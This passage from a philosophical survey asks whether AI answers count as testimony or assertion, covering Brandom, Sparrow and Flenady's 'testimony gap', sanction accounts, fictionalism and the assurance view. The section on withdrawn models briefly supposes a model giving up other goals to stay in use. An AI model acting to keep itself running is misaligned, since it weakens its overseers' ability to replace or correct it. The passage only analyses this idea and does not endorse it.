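Bell doubts that new categories help much. Calling something AI-testimony doesn't help anyone decide when to believe it or which of two systems to consult. The alternative is to reason as if the AI were a human testifier, while accepting that it probably isn't one, just as scientists study one system to learn about another.

The method comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. A conclusion about human testifiers carries over to AI systems only if the two share observable features, such as a track record, and those features are what produces or explains the conclusion in the human case. There must also be no known difference between humans and AI systems that would break this connection.

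When we choose between two experts in an unfamiliar field, we look at their records, whether other experts agree with them, and signs of bias, because these bear on who is likely to be right. They also bear on whether an AI system is likely to be right, and this seems to hold whether or not the system intends to inform.

Bell also uses the method to explain Amber Ross's argument about opaque AI. Patients reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, provided they haven't done the reasoning themselves, couldn't do it, and can't assess the evidence. Ross adapts these conditions to AI, arguing that deferring to an opaque system may be acceptable if neither people nor more transparent models can do the task on the required scale and nobody could explain the system's workings in the time available.

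This method seems more useful than another name, but it depends on spotting the differences that matter. Bell lists several, including that human testifiers can suffer consequences for what they say, and argues that most questions about the role AI systems play don't depend on them. Some questions probably do, though. If we believe doctors partly because a careless doctor can lose a licence, then an AI system with the same record gives its users less reason to believe it about something the record doesn't cover. Bell accepts that the method is a poor guide to questions that depend on a system's inner workings, which would include whether it was sincere.

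### Informants and mere sources

Edward Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. The same person can be both, so the distinction is not simply between people and things. A colleague who comes in and says "It's raining" is an informant, while one who comes in with wet hair and says nothing is a source of information about the weather.

Miranda Fricker took up the distinction in her work on testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give speakers too little credence. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that in ordinary use people already treat AI systems as informants. They push back on an answer ("That's not right") and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. They expect consistency, and evasive replies annoy them. The products encourage this by using the first person, apologising and taking back what they said.

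The paper draws its evidence from introspection and product design, and doesn't present it as formal social science. Some users, such as researchers who check every output, do treat the systems as mere sources.

*The Inconsistency Critique* is mainly about an exception people make when they treat a chatbot's statements as testimony. People who treat its statements about history or law this way tend to dismiss its statements about its own feelings without considering them. Yet they often accept "I'm uncertain about this claim", which is also a statement about the chatbot itself. The paper argues that anyone who relies on AI answers as testimony is committed to evaluating all of them by the same procedures, though not to believing them.

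None of this proves that the systems are informants, since people can mistakenly treat something as a speaker, as drivers do when they argue with satnavs. But the habit of treating these systems as speakers does bear on Lackey's definition. If a product invites questions, answers in sentences and accepts corrections, it is reasonable for a user to take its answers as conveying information, because its makers designed it to be read that way.

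### What depends on the answer

Wheeler argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020) that the question is not only about terminology, because how we classify a source of knowledge often has social and legal consequences. These consequences differ for believing a source, challenging it and assigning blame.

For justifying belief in AI answers, whether they count as testimony matters mostly to anti-reductionists, whose default right to believe applies only to testimony. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, notes more generally that if AI answers aren't testimony, we can't use the tools philosophers have developed for justifying belief in testimony.

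Christopher Green has argued that even the anti-reductionist should see no difference between learning from testimony and learning through an instrument. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he imagines replacing a human testifier with a device like a telescope that passes on the same information. He thinks the explanation of why the hearer's belief is justified keeps the same structure, and that deception is possible in both cases, since someone could stick a fake picture on the end of the telescope. Critics reply that the replacement removes an agent, and that agency may be part of what justified the belief. On the assurance view, the speaker's agency is essential to the justification.

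Whether an answer system counts as a testifier also affects what a user may ask of it. It makes sense to ask a testifier "How do you know?" and to expect reasons or a retraction. A user who doubts an instrument would sensibly test it or compare it with another one. Users can question an answer system as well as check it in these ways, but its apology after a complaint is useful only if it changes what the system will say next time.

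Whether the system counts as a testifier matters least for blame. Calling it one might tempt people to direct their complaints at it, since testifiers can lie or be careless. But people could still hold others responsible, just as a customer can hold a bank responsible when a clerk misstates a balance. Freiman describes AI answers as a problem of "many hands", in which so many people and programs contribute to a statement that it is hard to say who should answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. If so, the resident needed to know who accepted responsibility for the "Yes" before relying on it, whether or not the system counts as a testifier.

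## Assertion and the ability to answer for what is said

The demand that somebody accept responsibility for the reply about the water comes from the view that a speaker who asserts that *p* becomes answerable for it. Other people may ask for reasons, and the speaker has to supply them or back down. On this view, the main thing machines lack is answerability, not an intention to inform. If an answer system can't be answerable, it doesn't testify, even if it means to inform its users.

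### Brandom's account of assertion

Sparrow and Flenady take the view from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity, and to deny that it is made entirely of aluminium. For Brandom, knowing what "copper" means is knowing which other claims this one requires and rules out.

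Claims can require actions too. Brandom considers a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. He concludes that the child doesn't really understand the sentence. Adults hold each other to what they say in this way all the time, a practice he calls "scorekeeping".

Brandom's best-known contrast is with a trained parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot sorts red things from other things as well as a person does. But it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, and nobody can ask it to justify the squawk. He says that it labels things without describing them, as a measuring instrument does.

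A language model does better than the parrot, since it can say what follows from "That is red" and what conflicts with it. Sparrow and Flenady grant this, but reply that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. The point about stopping is weak, because driverless cars stop at red lights, and an agent that writes "the district figures are missing" may then look for them. Their case therefore depends on the point about responsibility.

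### The testimony gap

Writers on AI ethics already discuss a "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine causes harm and no human had enough control over it to be fairly blamed. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a "testimony gap" comes with it:

1. Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything.
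4. Giving testimony requires asserting something.
5. So what machines produce isn't testimony.
6. So a machine's output gives people a reason for belief only if a person vouches for it, that is, accepts responsibility for its quality.

They think the actions of machines distract people from this gap. In the debate about autonomous weapons, for instance, most attention goes to machines that fire. But a machine that only "tells" soldiers what the targets are is hardly less troubling if they then attack those targets as a matter of routine.

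Most writers accept that machines can't be responsible, though they give different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady's reason is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can make sense of that person feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere annoyance at the consequences by people's faces and voices, and we couldn't do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They don't insist on this explanation, since any reason for denying that machines are responsible would serve their argument. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a rival position, on which a complex enough AI system could in principle be a moral agent. Someone who holds that position could still think today's systems fall short.

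The argument's use of the word "responsible" is more vulnerable. Brandom's account of copper concerns a responsibility to give reasons, whereas remorse and punishment belong to moral responsibility, which is more demanding. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that we expect people to defend what they assert, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting themselves and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all of this fairly well. It is doubtful that machines lack responsibility in the sense of being able to give and respond to reasons, and the copper example doesn't show that assertion also requires being a fit target for blame.

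Sparrow and Flenady try to connect assertion with blame by pointing out that we blame people for careless claims. Speakers feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, colleagues stop consulting them, and professions punish malpractice. This shows that blame is a normal part of human assertion, but not that assertion requires it.

A smaller difference between chatbots and people doesn't depend on blame. A chatbot may retract its "Yes" when the resident objects, then give the same "Yes" to the neighbour a minute later. We would expect a person who did that to explain the inconsistency. The chatbot's commitment lasts only as long as the conversation, even if it gives excellent reasons for its answer. Developers could partly fix this by carrying corrections over from one user to the next, so it is a weaker obstacle than the lack of a face.

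### What a squawk is evidence for

Line 6 doesn't follow from line 5 alone, because many things that aren't testimony are still evidence. If the parrot is always right and squawks in the next room, there is very probably something red in there, even if nobody vouches for the parrot.

Sparrow and Flenady accept that the parrot's squawk is evidence, and answer with a distinction from Brandom. A hearer can use *what a human speaker said* as a premise, but with the parrot has to reason from the fact that it squawked and the fact that its squawks go with red things. Suppose a neighbour who works at the utility tells the resident that the water meets the standard. If anyone doubts it, the resident can send them to the neighbour, who ought to be able to back it up. A resident who relies on something like the parrot has to defend the inference alone.

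That is a real difference, but this answer concedes much of line 6. Once the hearer has concluded that there is something red in the next room, they can draw the same further inferences as they would from a person's report, such as that the thing is coloured and isn't green. A hearer who has checked the parrot's record also seems able to vouch for it. So line 6 comes close to requiring that somebody have independent grounds for thinking the source reliable, which reductionists already require of all testimony.

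The comparison makes answer systems seem easier to test than they are. A trainer can test the parrot's one sentence repeatedly, but an answer system composes new sentences. No one had a record of how often "Yes, your water meets the lead standard" was true for addresses like the resident's.

### What vouching takes

On Sparrow and Flenady's account, almost every machine that people rely on has someone responsible for it. A driver who thinks she is trusting the fuel gauge is really trusting the people who made and tested it.

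Sparrow and Flenady don't require someone who vouches for a machine to understand its inner workings. It can be enough that the person has watched it get things right over time, if their peers regard them as a good judge of such things. But the person vouching can't pass the responsibility back to the machine. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell to argue that "the machine said so" may excuse that person but doesn't justify the claim. The community can also withdraw its permission to rely on a machine, much as a later court can overturn a precedent.

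Some of the questions a community has to judge aren't technical. If police use a program's predictions to justify arrests in a minority neighbourhood that they have long over-policed, an engineer's word that the program works "reliably" doesn't settle whether the police should keep using it.

An engineer who had tested thousands of the water system's answers about public notices could vouch for how often such answers are right, but not for the "Yes" about this tap, which the engineer had never seen. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make in speech are always to particular people, and that this is a problem for attempts to fill the gap by holding the system's owner responsible. Even with the engineer's general assurance, nobody owes *the resident* an explanation. But making the engineer answer for every sentence would be unfair, as Sparrow and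 Flenady recognise, because nobody could have checked them all.

### Butlin and Viebahn on function and sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give an account of answerability that doesn't start from moral responsibility. They set two requirements an entity must meet to be able to assert. It must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

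After pretraining alone, a model lacks descriptive function, because its outputs are only supposed to be likely continuations of a text. Further training to be correct, or to stick to sources, may give it that function. It is less clear whether training on what raters like does so, since raters may reward a confident "Yes" whether or not it is true.

Williams and Bayne report what Butlin and Viebahn mean by being open to sanction. Three things have to be true:

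- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because human judgments of their answers shape how they behave. But Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility isn't bad for current chatbots, because they have no interests. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about something in itself or its surroundings.

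A thermometer illustrates why they want the condition about interests. It has a button that users press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

### Training penalties, withdrawn models and lost users

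Several things AI companies do to models look like sanctions. One is giving an answer a low score in training, but this only recalibrates the model by making similar answers less likely. The score also usually comes from raters or automated graders, not from the people who relied on the answer. Letting users rate answers would involve the people who relied on them, but it would also make the model look even more like the thermometer with the button.

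Withdrawing a model is more drastic, but it is a sanction only if withdrawal is bad for the model. If a model consistently gave up other goals to stay in use, an interpretationist would have some reason to say that it cared about doing so. Even then, withdrawal would work as a sanction on false statements only if the model could connect its withdrawal with those statements, and companies also retire accurate models when they have something better.

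When people stop believing its product, a company can notice, lose users and money, and change the product. It therefore meets all three conditions, which is a reason to ask whether the answers are the company's assertions, with the model as a kind of spokesperson.

The condition about interests can seem too strong, because a liar on a deathbed may have nothing left to lose but still makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that they require only that a speaker be *capable* of being sanctioned, and the dying liar is the kind of creature that can be harmed by losing credibility. This reply saves the condition as part of an account of what assertion is, but makes it less useful to a hearer, who wants to know whether this speaker has a reason to be careful now. The thermometer doesn't care about its readings, yet it becomes more accurate when people press the button, and someone who only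 wants the temperature has no reason to ask for more.

### Almotahari on respect

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives a different argument that also makes assertion depend on something that can go badly for the speaker. The paper uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. Assertion in this sense requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act on it.

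In a joint activity, discursive respect calls for respect in return. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help, then say you were only curious and leave as they start to explain, you have treated them badly. But you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is halfway through a sentence. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some in return, and concludes that it can't cooperate in the sense that assertion requires, so it can't assert.

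We may not be able to infer how chatbots are disposed toward us from what we owe them. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to anyone who can be harmed by its absence, for example by being made to feel small. An agent might not be vulnerable in that way but still be disposed to find out what its user needs and to get it right. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no obligation isn't the one that explains human cooperation. That may be so, but a resident who wants to know about lead could reasonably settle for the disposition without the obligation.

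Almotahari also allows that language models may pass on knowledge by reliable signalling, as macaques do with their calls. So even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only how people learn from chatbots and doesn't settle whether they can.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think both sides of this debate are partly right. Besides giving and retracting reasons, chatbots seem to switch between kinds of speech. Users who ask for a fairy tale don't complain that the chatbot "hallucinated" a dragon, and complaints about invented facts make sense only if the chatbot presented them as facts. But they also take seriously the objections that chatbots lack full understanding, beliefs, intentions and openness to sanction. Williams and Bayne don't think treating a chatbot as someone's spokesperson resolves the conflict, partly because it is often unclear whose spokesperson it would be.

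Williams and Bayne look at how children come to assert. A toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what they did today is doing something like what an older sibling does when describing a trip to the zoo. But the toddler may have only a hazy idea of what the word means, little grasp of other people's beliefs and no concern for a reputation. Still, toddlers do respond to correction, as when a carer tells them that the animal they called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne compare the toddler to a child who can take a few unsteady steps but isn't quite a walker yet. The toddler is a *proto-asserter*, with some of the abilities that assertion involves, or weak versions of them.

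They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of abilities. People who have been blind from birth can partly understand "red" from how others use the word, and a model trained on text might do the same. There is also some evidence that chatbots have states resembling beliefs. In one experiment they describe, researchers found a direction in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity in that direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way had the opposite effect.

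Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees, since one either asserts something or doesn't, as with promising or betting. Child development makes this hard to believe, because it would mean that a toddler goes from being unable to assert to being able to overnight. Williams and Bayne can also explain why the self-calibrating thermometer isn't a proto-asserter. It can't defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech or understand what it displays. They add that if engineers gave it those abilities, we would be less sure that it wasn't a proto-asserter.

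Proto-assertion describes current chatbots better than a flat yes or no does, but it is less helpful for deciding how to treat their answers. A toddler's abilities usually grow together, and until they have developed, an adult answers for what the toddler says. A chatbot's abilities may develop separately, so its understanding could become excellent while it still had no interests and nothing to lose. The resident would then be dealing with something better informed than most adults but less open to sanction than a four-year-old, which "halfway to asserting" doesn't describe very well.

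### Chatbots as characters in a game

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) denies that chatbots assert anything. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory takes chatbot output to be literally meaningless. Yet people ask Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso, hear "Ouagadougou" and learn something. Mallory proposes that these people are playing a game of make-believe, and so need not be deluded in treating Siri's words as meaningful.

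The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the real floor becomes a *prop*, and its shape determines what they are to imagine about the lava. A prop needn't be made for its role. An actor can use a banana as a dagger, for example. In the same way, a string of characters can be a prop in a game where people imagine that somebody has answered a question, even if nobody has.

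Mallory applies this to ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program was a person, we might expect her to have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum saw her reaction firsthand.

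People can learn about the real world from games of make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, but only to tell us where Crotone is. Mallory treats pocket calculators similarly. We "ask" for a sum and the calculator "answers", and we can rely on the answer because the calculator's outputs match the results of correct arithmetic. Whether we can rely on a particular chatbot in the same way depends on its design and data. The theory of make-believe leaves that question open, as Mallory intends.

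Williams and Bayne object that on this account a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop, although it seems much closer to being a real speaker. Some users also aren't playing a game of make-believe. Mallory agrees that a person who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it human, is simply mistaken. The resident who read "Yes" knew that it came from software, but seems to have been trying to find out about the water rather than imagining anything. And if Stone and Stojnić are right that a sentence can have meaning without an intention behind it, there is less need for make-believe to explain how people understand these answers.

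### Text with no stake behind it

A similar debate took place outside academic philosophy, on the forum LessWrong. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a user called TsviBT argues that people shouldn't publish text from a language model as if they had written it. Readers can't check most of what they read, so they keep track of which people have been right about which subjects. An author who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, continues to think about it, and can answer questions and make corrections. TsviBT argues that model-written text has no such stake or continuing inquiry behind it.

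Asking questions also helps readers trace where claims come from. Suppose David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one source, and he can find this out by asking them. Unsourced text makes this harder, and repetition of one claim can look like independent agreement.

Several commenters on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* disputed its claim about inquiry. One pointed out that a reasoning model given a hard problem runs code, looks things up and corrects itself, but conceded that the model learns nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT replied that the inquiry that matters is the kind that produces new concepts. That may be important for an essay, but answering a question about tap water only requires looking up the figures.

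Another commenter argued that how much the source matters depends on the text. A 2,000-digit number that refuted the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetical procedure, would be just as valuable if a machine had found it, because anyone could check it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they had witnessed would lose its value if a model had written it. The reply about the water falls between these cases. The resident could have checked it against the utility's report, but had asked the system partly to avoid reading the report.

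In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that expert authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth considering. This evidence is separate from the quality of the argument, and a reader with limited time may need it to decide whether to read the argument at all.

The most useful reply is that people can add their own testimony when they share such text. Someone who writes "I had a model summarise this document, I checked the summary closely and it is good" has given testimony about the summary. This is vouching in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, and it takes work. Under an earlier version of the forum's rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, authors who used AI help were expected to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. At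 that rate, a 1,000-word post takes at least 20 minutes to review. An answer system writes its replies on demand, so the first person who can review one is usually the person who asked the question.

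## The assurance view and what it implies for AI answers

On the assurance view, someone who shares a model's summary and adds "I checked this closely" gives readers a special reason to believe it that the summary alone did not, because they take responsibility for its truth. This goes further than the claim that speakers are answerable for their assertions, because it makes answerability a source of the hearer's warrant. The view's best-known defenders are Angus Ross, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. If they are right about how people learn from each other, nobody can learn from an AI system in quite the same way.

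### Words as evidence

In a 1986 paper, Ross raised a difficulty for the view that a speaker's words are evidence for what the speaker says. Hearers know that speakers choose their words, whereas patients don't choose to have measles spots. Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, illustrate the difficulty with a barometer. A working barometer is evidence of the air pressure, but if we find out that somebody is entering its readings by hand, we have to ask what that person is trying to do.

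Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) developed Ross's idea that telling gives a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Graham discusses two of Moran's examples, a footprint and a cigarette butt in an ashtray. Either may show who was in a room, but if we learn that someone left it there on purpose to make us believe that, we stop treating it as good evidence. Speakers usually intend to affect what people believe, so Moran argues that if their words were evidence, they would be doctored evidence.

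Moran also contrasts a photograph with a sketch, using Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*, as Petroff recounts in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*. A photographer takes pictures of a couple in a park and later finds that one picture seems to show the man's corpse in the bushes. The picture is evidence of a death whatever the photographer believed or intended. If he had drawn the corpse instead, a friend viewing the sketch would have to rely on his honesty and on what he meant it to show. For Moran, believing a speaker is like believing the sketch, because the hearer believes the person and not just the statement.

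Graham doubts that deliberate evidence is always tainted. We distrust the footprint because we imagine somebody trying to frame an innocent man, but a hiker who leaves clear boot prints so that her friends can see which path she took has given them good evidence. Moran also suggests that if speech were only a sign of what people believe, we should prefer signs that are harder to fake. Graham replies that a vast number of beliefs have no other signs, so we have to ask. Both replies seem right, so the fact that speech is deliberate doesn't show that words can't be evidence, though they may also give hearers something else.

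### Taking responsibility and inviting trust

Boyer (2019) presents Moran's question as a puzzle about how another person's word can give the person addressed a reason to believe, when that word is not an independent source of information about anything. Ross answers that the speaker offers a guarantee. Maitra and Nolan object that we don't usually guarantee things we can't control. If a friend wrongly tells us that house prices are about to rise, we may complain that the friend misled us, but not as we would about a failed guarantee.

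Moran usually speaks of assurance instead. Graham reconstructs the account on the pattern of Grice's three intentions. A speaker who tells someone that *p* intends:

1. that the hearer come to have a distinctive kind of reason to believe that *p*;
2. that the hearer recognise that the speaker is freely and openly taking responsibility for the truth of that belief, which gives the hearer a right to complain if the speaker can't live up to it;
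3. that this recognition be part of why the hearer has the reason.

If you see your host walk to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If your host tells you there is, you also have a right to complain to them if there isn't. On Graham's reading, you can reason that a speaker wouldn't have given you that right without good grounds for the statement.

*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Suppose a man clearly needs to know the time. You tell him it is noon, and he doesn't think this gives him even a weak reason to believe it. He has slighted you, unless he doubts something other than you, such as your watch, which he saw you bang against a lamp-post. A passer-by who overhears you and ignores what you said has not slighted you, because you didn't invite the passer-by to trust you.

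Speakers sometimes avoid giving this invitation. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother but wants to avoid a row. He says, as if to himself, that some of the remarks did seem a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but he has not told her anything, and she has no special right to demand that he justify his view.

For Hinchman, the warrant comes from the telling together with the hearer's trust, and the hearer needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable. Someone who believes a speaker only because of such evidence treats her as a "truth-gauge" and turns down her invitation to trust her. Hinchman compares this trust with our trust in memory. You can be warranted in believing that you had cereal for breakfast without first collecting evidence that your memory is good, as long as it is good on such matters.

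Nickel describes one argument for the assurance view in *Assurance views of testimony*. If someone challenges a belief that a hearer got from a speaker, the hearer can refer the challenger to that speaker, as the resident could with a neighbour who works at the utility. This is harder to explain if the speaker's words are just evidence that the hearer has to assess.

But the hearer can't pass on all of the responsibility. In an example from Maitra and Nolan, Irene directs Dean down a supposed shortcut and they get lost. If Dean knows nothing about Betsy, "Betsy told me it was a shortcut" is a poor defence for Irene to give. "Betsy told me, and she has always given me good directions" is much better because it cites Betsy's record, which is ordinary evidence.

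### Careless assurances

A sincere speaker may be careless or badly informed, and accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. Moran answers this in two stages, which Schmitt sets out in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. First, assurance makes the speaker's words a reason to believe. Second, whether that reason is good depends on whether the speaker is sincere and formed the belief with proper care. Moran insists that both stages are necessary. If you overhear "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", you can't ask whether the speaker is reliable about Spanish weather until you know whether they are telling anyone about it.

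Schmitt doubts that assurance contributes anything at the first stage. By the time the speaker finishes the sentence, she has either taken care or not, and the hearer's acceptance can't change that. She can still offer only to take the consequences if she turns out to have been careless. That offer gives the hearer no more reason to believe that *p* than an offer to flip a coin, tell the hearer to believe whatever it decides, and make amends if the belief proves false.

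Schmitt also argues that accepting an invitation to trust someone gives the hearer a practical reason rather than a reason to believe. If you accept an invitation to dinner, you have a reason to go, but a serious enough threat can outweigh it. A threat can outweigh the reason to trust someone in the same way. It can't outweigh evidence that *p*, because the danger of believing that *p* has no bearing on whether *p* is true.

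Hinchman avoids the problem of the careless speaker by denying that the hearer gets any warrant if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject. But then the warrant seems to come from the speaker's trustworthiness, which makes it harder to see what the invitation contributes. Nickel draws a possible answer from Hinchman's later papers. Suppose Henrik has a device that reads Serena's beliefs, and it shows that she thinks the leftovers in the fridge are still edible. Henrik has just had food poisoning, so what is good enough for Serena may not be good enough for him. If she knows this and *tells* him that the leftovers are fine, she can apply his standard instead of her own.

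This is the best reason to think that being told something gives a listener more than knowing what a reliable person believes. The water reply lacked this adjustment. "Water meets lead standard" might be enough for someone who wanted a rough idea of the city's water, but the resident needed to know about one tap. Still, a critic can describe Serena's contribution without mentioning responsibility, by saying she is reliable about the question Henrik is really asking.

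Assurance can also matter as evidence. Speakers know that hearers may hold them to account, so they have a reason to take care, and hearers know this too. Maitra and Nolan build a rival theory on this idea. In their "staking view", speakers stake their reputations on what they say, and hearers treat the stake as evidence. The view keeps much of what is attractive in Moran's account and rejects only the claim that the reason assurance gives hearers to believe isn't evidence. It also explains why Schmitt's coin-flipper is unconvincing, since an offer to pay for mistakes is a good sign only if the speaker could have avoided them.

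### Eavesdroppers

Lackey's objection concerns people whom the speaker has not assured of anything. In a case that Schmitt quotes from her 2008 work, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Ben is right and has excellent grounds. Earl is eavesdropping, and he knows as much as Kate does about how reliable Ben is. Both come to believe in the affair because of what Ben said. On the assurance view, Kate has a reason that Earl lacks, but Earl seems to learn just as much.

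Ross and Hinchman can point to real differences between Kate and Earl. Kate could resent Ben if he turned out to be untrustworthy, and Ben could feel slighted if she didn't believe him. Lackey doubts that Earl's position is so different. Schmitt thinks Kate probably does have special grounds for resentment that Earl lacks, but agrees with Lackey that they are irrelevant to whether the boss is having an affair.

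Hinchman accepts that an overhearer needs evidence of the speaker's reliability and that the person addressed doesn't. This difference doesn't show in Lackey's example, because Kate and Earl have the same good evidence about Ben. Suppose instead that a traveller asks a passer-by the way to the station, and a second traveller, equally lost, overhears the answer. Neither knows anything about the passer-by. Hinchman would have to say that the traveller who asked can be warranted in setting off and the other can't. That is hard to believe, because the directions are equally likely to be right for both.

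Moran has an easier reply, since he thinks Kate and Earl get the same reason. Only Kate has the right to complain, but Earl knows that she has it. Graham compares this with speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but that enforcement lets everyone on the road count on other drivers to keep roughly to the limit. The comparison answers the eavesdropper objection but creates a problem for Moran, because Earl is treating Kate's right to complain as a sign that Ben has probably been careful, which looks like evidence.

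On Moran's account, Earl still depends on Ben having assured *somebody*. Schmitt gives a case in which nobody assures anyone. You overhear someone answer a question, and you believe the answer. Later you learn that the person was a student taking an exam, who wasn't inviting the examiner to rely on the answer. You might lower your confidence, especially if the student was a beginner facing the hardest question, but you wouldn't conclude that you never had any reason to believe the answer.

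### The argument that answer systems cannot assure

Suppose, despite these objections, that human assurance does give a special reason to believe. An argument about AI answers follows:

1. To assure someone that *p*, a speaker must freely accept responsibility for the truth of *p*.
2. Neither an answer system nor any part of it can accept such responsibility.
3. So an answer system can't assure anyone of anything.
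4. So a user who takes its answer as an assurance is mistaken about what reason she has to believe it.

Premise 1 comes from Moran, who holds that a speaker's words have their special value "only as a free declaration". Lawlor (*Telling as Joint Action*, 2019) notes that Moran says little about this freedom, except that the speaker must be conscious of what she is doing. The freedom can't require planning, because Moran counts blurted remarks as tellings. In Lawlor's example, Sabine blurts out "you are so competitive!" to a friend at tennis, and she is still responsible for the remark. She wouldn't be if someone had produced the words by electrically stimulating her brain, although, as Moran says, people might learn something from words produced that way.

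An AI answer is like the words that the electricity produced in that nobody vouches for either. But the answer fits the question, and an agent may have planned it much more carefully than Sabine planned her outburst. Unlike the agent, though, Sabine has to live with the fact that her friend can hold the remark against her.

Premise 2 has wide support, as Sparrow and Flenady note. An article in The Conversation argues that, if the assurance view is right, ChatGPT could be a trustworthy speaker only if it could take responsibility for what it says. Being able to defend and retract an answer isn't enough for Moran, because the hearer's reason to believe the speaker depends on a right to complain, and a careless speaker would want to avoid that complaint. The resident can complain to the chatbot and will probably get an apology, but the prospect of a complaint gave the chatbot no reason to check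 the district. A future system that was conscious and had something to lose might be different, so premise 2 is safest as a claim about current systems.

Line 4 is weaker than it may look. Suppose a shopper buys a used washing machine, wrongly believing it comes with a guarantee. The shopper is mistaken about one reason for expecting it to work, but the machine may still be excellent, and its record may show this. Line 4 also doesn't apply to users who never took the answer as an assurance.

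The argument also doesn't show that answer systems can't testify. Graham points out that small children tell us where their toys are without assuring us of anything in Moran's sense. People can also hedge a statement but not an assurance. Assuring seems to be one of several ways of telling.

### Assurance by social convention

Premise 1 would be false if social rules could make an utterance an assurance whatever the speaker's state of mind. At an auction, someone who raises a hand at the right moment has made a bid, even if they were thinking about something else. Schmitt describes an assurance view of this kind, in which norms of communication make demands on speakers and permit the people they address to trust them. Nickel discusses similar views in which the norms of assertion entitle hearers to believe what speakers say. An answer system replies to people's questions in sentences that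 look like assertions, so it might seem to assure those people by convention.

But a convention of this kind works only if there is someone it can bind. A cat that lifts its paw at an auction hasn't made a bid. The rules for assertion can make an inattentive speaker responsible because the speaker can bear responsibility, and according to premise 2, answer systems can't.

It is also doubtful that the convention exists. Lawlor suggests that conventions help settle when a listener ought to go along with a speaker. By default, people listen to a deathbed confession but not to a stranger on a soapbox. There is no such settled practice for chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Even if society adopted a rule that people may believe chatbots, the rule would help users only if the answers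 were mostly true.

### Assurance from someone else

The system might not need to accept responsibility if a person or company did so for it. A manufacturer can guarantee every kettle it sells without inspecting each one. Similarly, a company could promise to take responsibility for everything its system displays. Whether any company does so depends partly on its terms, but we can evaluate the idea without them.

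A blanket promise of this kind would not be assurance as Moran understands it. The hearer should be able to assume that the belief has survived the speaker's own reflection, and nobody at the company reflected on whether this resident's water met the standard. The company would instead be offering to take the consequences of errors, which Schmitt found to be no reason for belief. On the staking view, the promise would give users more reason to believe the answers, because a company that had to pay for each false answer would have a strong motive to prevent them, and users could count that motive as evidence.

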